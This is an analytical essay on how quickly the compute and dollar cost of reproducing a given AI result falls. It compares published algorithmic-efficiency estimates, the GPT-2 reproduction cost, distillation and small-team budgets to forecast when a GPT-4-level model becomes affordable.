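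Ranges would have helped only if Cotra had made them wider than her evidence suggested. The studies she cited suggested that the computing needed for a given result halved every 13 to 36 months, which is a 3- to 25-fold gain in efficiency over five years. The later estimate of 200% a year implies a 243-fold gain, about ten times the fastest of those rates. Hernandez and Brown had measured how quickly researchers improved on an image classifier from 2012, and Alexander cites later work showing that measured progress can be ten times slower on an easy task like that than on a hard one. Even careful statistical analysis of the available data would have missed this, because nobody had yet measured progress on the kind of task she needed to forecast.

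## How fast does the cost of a given AI result fall?

The computation needed to match an existing language model falls about threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to published estimates. The decline was slower in the best-documented single case. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell about 2.5-fold a year until January 2026, partly because computing got cheaper.

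### Measuring a gain in efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation it took to reach the same level of performance at two dates. They divide the earlier amount by the later one. If a test score took 10^21 FLOP in 2020 and 10^20 FLOP in 2022, efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. To work out how much the cost falls, a forecaster has to multiply this gain by the gain in computing per dollar.

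Hernandez and Brown reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition rose 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. They also cite a 2013 review by Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical search. In many of those areas, better methods had contributed 50% to 100% as much progress as better hardware. Grace thought these figures were optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems that are improving quickly.

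Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured gain from newer methods can depend heavily on the performance level chosen as the target. An old method can reach an easy target with somewhat more computation, so the gain looks small. The gain looks enormous if the target is so hard that an old method might need an almost unlimited amount of computation to reach it.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to hundreds of published models instead of retraining old ones:

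L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, E is the part of the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. N_eff and D_eff are the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of training text. Each is the actual amount multiplied by a factor that grows every year, e^(gt) for parameters and e^(ht) for text, because better methods make a model perform as if it were larger and trained on more text. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so the computation needed for a given error falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year.

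They estimated this factor at about three, so the requirement halves roughly every eight months. But the formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result badly and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose writer worked on the 2024 study, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". It also recalculates the 95% confidence interval with newer data, giving a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

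### Sixfold or sixtyfold?

Two estimates from late 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training computation F:

C = k · log F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more computation, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes within each generation using the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's rise in b with unchanged methods, a developer would have needed about six times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

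Because k is the divisor in an exponent, a small error in k greatly changes the estimated yearly fall. The estimate is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues did not know why the Llama 3.1 estimate was so different.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured the fall more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on an index that averages ten tests, he listed the models that had reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

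That average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, which falls 30,000-fold a year. Leaving it out lowers the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The first model on that line is Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of computation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week, but the line stays steep even without Grok 3. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

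| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Range | Hundredfold fall takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | not given | 8.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5–64 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1–50 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, newsletter writer's guess | 10-fold | 2–50 | 2.0 years |
| Scher, overall estimate | 20-fold | 2–200 | 1.5 years |

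The two newer estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures how fast followers catch up with an existing result, while Ho and colleagues measure how much improvements in methods contribute to the most capable models. Catching up is easier because followers know the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. A small team is nearly always a follower, so Scher's measure is the relevant one for it.

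His method probably overstates the rate, though. His index includes recent tests that older models weren't trained for. Newer models also raise their scores by doing much more computation per answer, which isn't counted as training. And because he selects the model with the least training computation at each score, any underestimate of a model's computation looks like progress. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same approach in an appendix and considered it unreliable. Their results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

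Scher also predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index after about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in September 2025 that scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so he was predicting a twentyfold fall. A critic who had called his method unreliable replied with a forecast of 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall, so they disagreed more about the method than about the coming year. Scoring these forecasts will require the 2025 version of the index, because its mix of tests changes over time.

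### Do small training runs gain as much?

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

Researchers trained small language models and removed modern improvements one at a time to measure how much extra computation each removal required. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than half. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for three things the researchers didn't test, including better data, brought the total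 gain to about 76-fold. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the training run. Compared with the LSTM, the network design it replaced, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a high error level and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The researchers extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of text, which DeepMind worked out for its Chinchilla model, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes by 2.6. Together, these changes reduced the computation needed about 3,360-fold. The first two, which help more in larger training runs, account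 for 88% of that reduction, measured in logarithms.

The extrapolation is very long. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth of GPT-2's, and their LSTM results stop roughly five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets. An earlier version of the paper put the total about twice as high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence that progress has favoured large scales conclusive, which seems too strong. Epoch AI's newsletter describes it as persuasive but not decisive. The newsletter also notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and that better data explains this more easily.

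Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones. They estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law. But one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10^16 FLOP in about 25 seconds. At November 2026 rental prices, $10,000 buys about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, within a factor of three of the 2023 budget in their calculation. A ten-person team with $10,000 is therefore a large developer by this experiment's standards and already gets most of the transformer's advantage.

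The finding matters more for what such a team can expect next, because the switch to transformers has already happened and can't be repeated. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each word. If developers train these with a larger budget each year, the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extends the first trend would overestimate future savings for a team that already uses transformers.

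Forecasts about a fixed result are also difficult because the cost of reproducing it may fall more slowly over time, even while the largest developers' efficiency keeps rising. As methods improve, reproducing the result takes less and less computation, so methods that work best at large scale help less.

Better data may matter more to small teams than better network designs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gains come from data, though he sees signs that methods have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs from GPT-2 onwards with public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At face value, their results suggest that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data, although they warn that this reading is naive. But Li and colleagues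 (2024), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Both findings may be right, since text chosen to resemble test questions can raise test scores without making a model much better at predicting text in general. Many of the improved collections are free to download, so small teams can use them without paying for the filtering.

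### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

GPT-2 is an unusually good test case because both its original training cost and the costs of later efforts to match it have been published. OpenAI trained it in 2019 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a compact program for training a similar model from scratch. He counts a run as matching GPT-2 if it beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests.

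Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for January 2026. The original run cost about $43,000 at $8 per TPU per hour. Nanochat beat its score in 3.04 hours on a rented server with eight H100s, for about $73. By Karpathy's calculation, the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

His arithmetic is right. Thirty-two TPUs at $8 an hour each for 168 hours cost $43,008, and 3.04 hours at $24 an hour cost $72.96. The cost therefore fell by a factor of 589, or 2.49 per year over seven years. The $24 rate is $3 per chip, close to what renters were paying at the time.

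The $43,000 figure is uncertain because Karpathy describes 32 chips, while Google charged $8 an hour for a board with four chips. Press reports in 2019 mentioned 256 TPU cores, which would be 32 boards, so the total is probably right and "chips" was probably a mistake for "boards". If OpenAI used only 32 chips, the original run cost about $10,800 and the cost fell 2.0-fold per year.

According to Willison (2025), the $100 advertised when nanochat came out paid for four hours of training and a model that could hold a conversation. Slightly outperforming GPT-2 took about 12 hours and cost $288. That cost fell to $73 in three and a half months on the same type of server at the same rent, so better methods and data account for all of the fall. nanochat's leaderboard shows the time dropping to 2.76 hours in February 2026 and to 2.02 hours in March, when a contributor switched to a different text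 collection. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, a software company's blog post, reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40.

The next table divides the fall in cost up to January 2026 between cheaper computing and everything else. In 2026 dollars, the original run cost about $55,000. The TPU board rented for $8 an hour and had a peak speed of about 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, while an H100 rents for $3 an hour and has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. After inflation, a dollar rented 6.9 times as much peak computing in 2026 as in 2019.

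| | Improvement over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching GPT-2, after inflation | 750-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Peak computing per dollar | 6.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Methods, data and better use of the chips | 110-fold | 2.0-fold |

The hardware figure agrees with a separate calculation. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates that the cost of a fixed amount of computation fell 114-fold between 2012 and 2026, assuming an H100 rents for $1.50 an hour. At nanochat's rate of $3 an hour, the fall would be 57-fold, or about 7.5-fold every seven years if the decline was steady.

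The remaining 110-fold drop is harder to divide between better use of the chips and less computation, because nobody has published how much of the TPUs' peak speed OpenAI achieved. If OpenAI achieved 20% and nanochat achieves 40%, better use of the chips accounts for a factor of two and the computation needed fell 55-fold, an efficiency gain of 1.8-fold a year. The gain is smaller if OpenAI used 32 single chips.

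The computation needed to match GPT-2 has fallen much more slowly than the estimates for language models in general. A threefold yearly gain would have reduced it about 2,200-fold in seven years. At 16-fold a year, matching GPT-2 would now take one H100 less than a tenth of a second. Scher claims his rate only for the past couple of years and the next year, and the GPT-2 record is a good reason not to extend it to a decade.

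GPT-2 was also already a transformer, so its reproduction could not gain from the switch to transformers, the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. A threefold rate measured from 2012 includes that switch. A team that starts from today's methods should probably expect a rate closer to GPT-2's after the initial catch-up period. One case is not enough to establish this, especially since the slow rate might be peculiar to small models.

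The $73 also covers only the final run, not Karpathy's time, his failed experiments or those of the volunteers whose improvements he adopted. A model that matches GPT-2 on 22 tests may still be worse at something the tests don't cover.

### The price of using a model

The price of using a model can fall while the cost of training it stays the same, for example when a competitor cuts its prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of test performance falls five- to tenfold a year, which they attribute to competition, better hardware and better methods. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so sellers have little room for large margins. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better methods cut the price about threefold a year.

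This is close to the threefold estimate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both, along with a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one figure is for the computation needed to train a model and another is for the computation needed to run it.

The rate also varies with the quality of the answers. On a test of difficult science questions, the price of the best performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the weakest fell only 1.7-fold. New results seem to get cheaper faster than old ones here too, as the GPT-2 case would suggest.

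The total cost of running the newest models on a standard set of tests has stayed flat or risen, because these models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before answering. For some models, a single run of a software engineering test now costs thousands of dollars.

The costs of training a model and using it can even move in opposite directions. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training computation of Qwen2.5-72B and performed better. But it costs more to use, because the price per word is similar and it writes many more words per answer. Suppose one model costs $1 million to train and one cent per question, while another costs $100,000 to train and five cents per question. The second is cheaper overall only up to 22.5 million questions. In a forecast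 that covered only training costs, it would look cheaper at any level of use.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Epoch AI's newsletter describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters. It took about 3% as much computation to train as BERT.

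Training a student model to match its teacher with 3% of the teacher's training computation is usually counted as a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But training both models takes 103% of the original computation, so only someone who gets the teacher without paying to train it saves anything. Published figures for training computation normally leave out the teacher. Part of the measured fall in the cost of a result therefore comes from companies benefiting from stronger models that other companies paid to train.

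For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded from their main estimate any models they knew to be distilled. Scher thinks this is a mistake when estimating how fast others catch up, since followers will use whatever models exist. He seems right about that, but the choice may matter less than either side's argument implies, because Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models. However, developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in the "undistilled" group.

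The student's developer still has to pay for the teacher's answers. A billion tokens (words or parts of words) at $10 per million would cost $10,000, the entire budget of the smallest teams considered here. With an open-weight teacher, the team pays only for the computing.

Distillation makes an existing level of performance cheaper, but unlike better training methods, it generally can't produce a student much better than its teacher. A team that relies on it has to wait until someone else has trained a strong enough model and lets others use it. The developer can also withdraw access later. Scher cites a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the team can keep the copy it has downloaded.

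## What would a small team have to be able to afford?

A ten-person team with $10,000 for computing can adapt an open-weight model or train one as good as GPT-2, but it would need about 40,000 times as much money to match the best current models. A forecast of when small teams can afford "an AI like that" therefore has to specify whether the team wants to adapt a model that someone else released, repeat a past result from scratch, match the best models, or do original research that needs many experiments.

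### Four targets

Adapting an open-weight model means training it further on examples of the work it should do. DeepSeek (2024) reports that this stage took 5,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, which was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out that December. That is $10,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and about 0.2% of the computing for the whole training run. The figure excludes practice runs, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model for V3 to learn from.

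Memory may be a bigger obstacle than price. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, but a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A team would have to compress the model or rent several connected servers. Smaller open-weight models avoid this problem.

Repeating a past result can be very cheap if the result is old enough. The $73 run that Willison describes matched GPT-2 in January 2026, seven years after the original. Matching newer results costs more. Pilz and colleagues report that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original $4.6 million cost, a price that a team with $1 million could have paid.

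No small team can afford to match the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, from early 2025, cost about $400 million. Developers behind the frontier can get close for much less. DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, but V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, more than five times the largest budget considered here.

The cost of original research depends on how many training runs an idea needs and how large they are. Suppose a team tests 20 changes to a training method, trying each one three times to rule out luck. At $73 a run, the 60 runs cost about $4,400.

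The same experiment on a larger model could use up a $100,000 budget. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long well-known models take to train on university hardware. Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, takes about four days on eight H100s. At November 2026 rents, 60 such runs would cost about $136,000. Some useful research is much cheaper. The paper's own study timed nearly 3,000 combinations of models, chips and settings in about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $6,000 even if every chip were an H100.

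### Why the final run understates the bill

Published training costs usually cover only the final run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated three different costs for GPT-4:

- $40 million for the hardware and energy of the final run
- $90 million for the hardware used over the model's whole development
- $800 million to buy the hardware

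The first figure is so much lower than the last because it includes only the value that the chips lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year. By their formula, a run that occupies a new $10 million cluster for three months costs about $800,000, plus electricity. That makes sense for a company that will keep using the cluster, but a team that buys one for a single project needs the whole $10 million. Renting avoids this, but when Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, their estimates were about twice as high on average.

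The $90 million includes experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues assume that a developer's total computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. They based this range on only a few cases. Meta's developers put the total cost of their OPT-175B model at roughly twice that of its largest run. For BLOOM, another large open model, the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies a factor of 2.7. A small team that follows a published method could probably stay near the bottom of the range, while one with a new idea might exceed the top.

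Staff are the other large cost. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, including pay in shares, and computing hardware for 47% to 64%. If hardware's share was the same for GPT-4, the $90 million spent on it implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million, or 3.5 to 5 times the cost of the final run. This total excludes buying data and building the data centre.

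A small team's wages can easily exceed its computing budget. Cottier and colleagues assume base salaries of about $150,000, plus 25% to 40% for taxes and benefits. At those rates, ten people cost about $1,000 per working hour, so ten hours of their work costs as much as a $10,000 computing budget. Students and volunteers cost less, which is one reason universities and hobbyists can attempt projects that wouldn't make sense for a company.

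DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in its report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Two of V3's main design features came from its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, and the total doesn't include the cost of developing them. If the range that Cottier and colleagues use applies here, computing for the whole project cost between $7 million and $22 million.

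DeepSeek also needed 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At $30,000 each, the price Khandelwal and colleagues give for an H100, the chips alone would cost about $61 million.

The reported GPU-hours for the final run are plausible. Formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of this size, within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure. The price per hour is less certain. At the H100 rental price of November 2026, the same number of hours would cost $8.2 million, so an exact repeat of this run has become more expensive since 2024.

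### Two budgets under the same rate of progress

Cheaper computing and better methods help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues therefore pair the access effect with a performance effect, in which a given budget buys a better model. They adapted this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to the amount of training data a model needs.

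Suppose one developer can spend $1 billion on a training run and another can spend $100,000, and that both budgets stay fixed. Suppose also that the cost of a fixed result falls fourfold a year, roughly what happens if chips double in price-performance every two years and methods improve threefold a year. The table shows how much each developer would have to spend today to get the same result.

| Years from now | $1 billion buys what today costs | $100,000 buys what today costs |
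|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100,000 |
| 2 | $16 billion | $1.6 million |
| 4 | $256 billion | $26 million |
| 6 | $4.1 trillion | $410 million |
| 8 | $66 trillion | $6.6 billion |

The small developer can afford today's billion-dollar result in 6.6 years (ln(10,000) / ln(4)). By then the large developer can afford a run 10,000 times as big. The gap between them is 6.6 years for every result. For example, a result that would cost $20 billion today is 2.2 years away for the large developer and 8.8 years away for the small one.

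Large developers have also been raising their budgets. If the billion-dollar budget grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $43 billion after three years. The small developer would need another 9.4 years to match what the large one could do at that point. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret, so small developers may not get the full fourfold gain.

### When does the gap stop mattering?

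Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap in performance will nevertheless shrink. Their "meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget. They use a formula for how a language model's error in predicting text depends on its training computation:

error = 1.7 + 1,070 · C^(−0.155)

C is the computation in FLOP, scaled up for improvements in methods, and 1.7 is the error that no model can remove. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the error remaining above 1.7. A large developer that has already removed most of that error has little left to gain.

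In their main scenario, two developers start by spending $1,000 each on a run. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Each year, both also get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and methods that are 2.8 times better. By their formula, the gap in error grows for about 3.3 years, peaks at 0.20, and then shrinks. After ten years, the second developer is spending $336 million on a run and the gap is 0.09. The timing depends heavily on the formula's exponent. With an older estimate of the exponent, the gap peaks after about ten years.

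At November 2026 rents, the formula gives a gap in error of about 0.25 between the budgets of $100,000 and $1 billion. If the cost of a result falls fourfold a year, the gap shrinks to 0.16 after two years and 0.07 after six, even though the large developer always uses 10,000 times as much computation.

The two papers are therefore compatible on the arithmetic, but they make different assumptions about whether performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to stay ahead as long as there is no ceiling and better performance remains valuable, but accept that smaller developers would catch up if returns diminished quickly. Gundlach and colleagues assume that error approaches a floor and that most useful abilities depend on it.

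In a follow-up by the same research group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually lasts, and closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation).

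The same pair of models can converge on one measure and stay far apart on another. Suppose a small team's model gets 99% of steps right and a frontier model gets 99.9% right. The gap is less than one percentage point. But in a task where every step has to succeed, the small team's model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, compared with 693 for the frontier model. If both models then make a tenth as many errors, the gap in accuracy shrinks to 0.09 points, yet the frontier model can still complete tasks ten times as long. (This assumes that errors at different steps are independent.)

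Which measure to use depends on what the team needs. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human at chess, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a supercomputer. But a trading firm whose model has to beat its rivals' models may lose money if its model is even slightly worse. The dispute matters less for predicting when a small team could afford a fixed result, because both sides agree that the result gets cheaper until a small budget covers it.

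The evidence that the gap is already shrinking is weakest for teams that train their own models. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best ones on a standard test. But a user who pays those prices benefits from training that a company has already paid for. When Gundlach and colleagues compared open models by size, a rough proxy for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they call these data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by trial and error or from text they generate, since these no longer just imitate a fixed body of human writing.

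### What university researchers can use

University research groups are often small teams, and many have little computing power. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing. 17% reported using GPUs to experiment with training models with fewer than a billion parameters from scratch. The respondents came through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages are a rough guide to academia as a whole.

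Access also varied widely by location. One respondent had trouble finding GPUs anywhere in the Middle East, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s.

Academics can do more with this hardware than many of them assume. Pythia-1B's developers trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100s, the generation before the H100, could repeat the run in 18 days with well-chosen settings, or 41 days with default ones. They extrapolated from a few timed training steps, so a real run would probably take somewhat longer. Estimates based on the chips' advertised speed were too optimistic by a factor of about six for default settings, so an affordability date calculated from a specification sheet may be too early.

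A team can spend less on hardware if it accepts slower training. A $4,000 computer with two consumer graphics cards would take 108 days to train Pythia-1B, while a $130,000 machine with four H100s would take eight. Training the larger Pythia-6.9B would take 32 days on eight H100s. Renting them for that long would cost about $18,000 at November 2026 prices, which is more than a $10,000 budget but well within a $100,000 one.

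None of this makes frontier models easier for a small team to train. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 would take 80 years on four chips as fast as DeepSeek's. Khandelwal and colleagues write that the gap between industry and academic computing is growing, but a survey from a single month can't show that. Pilz and colleagues cite Besiroglu and others, who also find a widening gap and call it a "compute divide."

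### What the open-weight lag measures

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities, published in October.

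The true lag may be longer than the general index suggests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag would be nearly eight months. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and some hosts may run them badly.

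These figures measure how soon people can download a model comparable to the frontier, and are weak evidence of what a small team could train. Companies with far larger budgets train the leading open-weight models. If they all stopped releasing them, the lag would start to grow, but small teams could still train the same models as before. If OpenAI released the parameters of its best model, the lag would fall to zero, but small teams still couldn't afford to train that model.

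For a team adapting an existing model, the open-weight lag is the right starting estimate of the wait, but the team must also pay to adapt and run the model. For a team training its own model, the wait depends on its budget. In the example with $100,000 and $1 billion, the wait was 6.6 years, about 20 times the four-month open-weight lag.

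## How should the track record set an affordability date?

Training a model that matches GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of March 2023, will probably first cost $100,000 or less around spring 2028, if nobody has done it for that amount already. The 80% range runs from March 2027 to March 2032. It is wide mainly because of uncertainty about how quickly better training methods reduce the computation needed. The forecast assumes a team of about ten people repeating a past result from scratch on rented chips, and it counts only the cost of the final run.

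### The date at fixed rates

Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in 2023 dollars. That cost would have to fall 400-fold to reach $100,000. They assume that the price-performance of AI chips improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which is 38%, or 0.322 in natural log units. If only chips improved, reaching $100,000 would take ln(400) / 0.322 = 5.99 / 0.322, or 18.6 years.

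Better methods add their own yearly rate of improvement to the divisor. Cotra's assumption of a 30% gain each year adds 0.262, which shortens the wait to 10.2 years. A threefold gain each year adds 1.099 and shortens it to 4.2 years.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Cost falls each year by a factor of | Wait from March 2023 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 18.6 years | October 2041 |
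| 30% (Cotra) | 1.8 | 10.2 years | June 2033 |
| 2-fold (the GPT-2 record) | 2.8 | 5.9 years | early 2029 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 4.1 | 4.2 years | June 2027 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's newsletter) | 14 | 2.3 years | June 2025 |
| 20-fold (Scher) | 28 | 1.8 years | January 2025 |

The other inputs affect the date far less. With a threefold gain in efficiency, raising the hardware rate across Epoch AI's whole confidence interval, from 36% to 66% a year, brings the date forward by about six months. Doubling the starting cost to $80 million pushes it back by about the same amount. The hardware rate may be too low, because Cottier and colleagues took it from chips' speed at 32-bit precision, which misses one-time gains from number formats with fewer bits.

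### Scharre's projection

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, made almost the same calculation for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to estimate how long high training costs would prevent most people from getting powerful models. He started from a cost of $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022, the year OpenAI finished training it. He assumed that chip price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. Matching GPT-4 would then cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

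Scharre doesn't say when the cost would fall to $100,000, but on his curve it does so 4.7 years after the start, or in early 2027 if the curve starts in mid-2022. The table's threefold row gives June 2027. Scharre's higher starting cost and slightly slower efficiency gain, 2.7-fold a year, would both make his date later, so it is earlier only because his curve starts about nine months sooner.

He also gives 95% intervals for both rates. If chips and methods both improve at the fastest rates in those intervals, the curve reaches $100,000 in about August 2025. At the slowest rates, it does so in about August 2029. This range is wider than a true 95% interval, because two independent rates would seldom both be extreme.

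In one of Scharre's scenarios, US export controls cut Chinese developers off from better chips. Improved methods alone would lower their cost to $100,000 in about 6.3 years, only 19 months later than for everyone else. Scharre concludes that denying someone hardware delays a given capability by a few years at most, as long as better methods stay public. He doubts they will, because leading companies have begun to keep theirs secret.

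Scharre calls these figures projections of current trends, not predictions. He also points out that a twofold error in the starting cost stays twofold at every later date, whereas an error in a growth rate compounds.

### What developers had achieved by late 2026

Scharre's forecast of $4 million for 2024 looks accurate so far. DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost $5.6 million that December, and its developer reported that the model matched GPT-4o, a stronger successor to GPT-4.

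The evidence for 2025 depends on which model counts as a match. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and the smaller almost ten times fewer. At the November 2026 rental price of $2.95 per H100-hour, training would cost $6.2 million for the larger model and roughly $620,000 for the smaller. Scharre's curve gives about $950,000 for 2025.

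According to OpenAI, the larger model outperforms o3-mini, one of its reasoning models from early 2025, so it very likely beats GPT-4 at mathematics and coding. But it costs 62 times the budget. The smaller one costs about six times the budget, but whether it matches GPT-4 depends on the test, because a small model that reasons at length can beat GPT-4 at mathematics and still know fewer facts.

These two models also give a rough estimate of the efficiency gain. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the larger model and 3 × 10^23 for the smaller. Scharre uses an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which is seven times the larger model's total and 70 times the smaller's. Those ratios, spread over the 2.4 years between the releases, imply a yearly gain of 2.2-fold if only the larger model matches GPT-4, and nearly sixfold if the smaller one does.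 Epoch AI's newsletter gives a similar range of two- to fivefold by comparing the smaller model with GPT-3, which used about the same amount of computation.

Both estimates may be too optimistic for a small team. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends upstream of the final system, partly because distillation can otherwise hide costs. If OpenAI trained the smaller model on the outputs of stronger ones, a team without access to such models would need more than $620,000.

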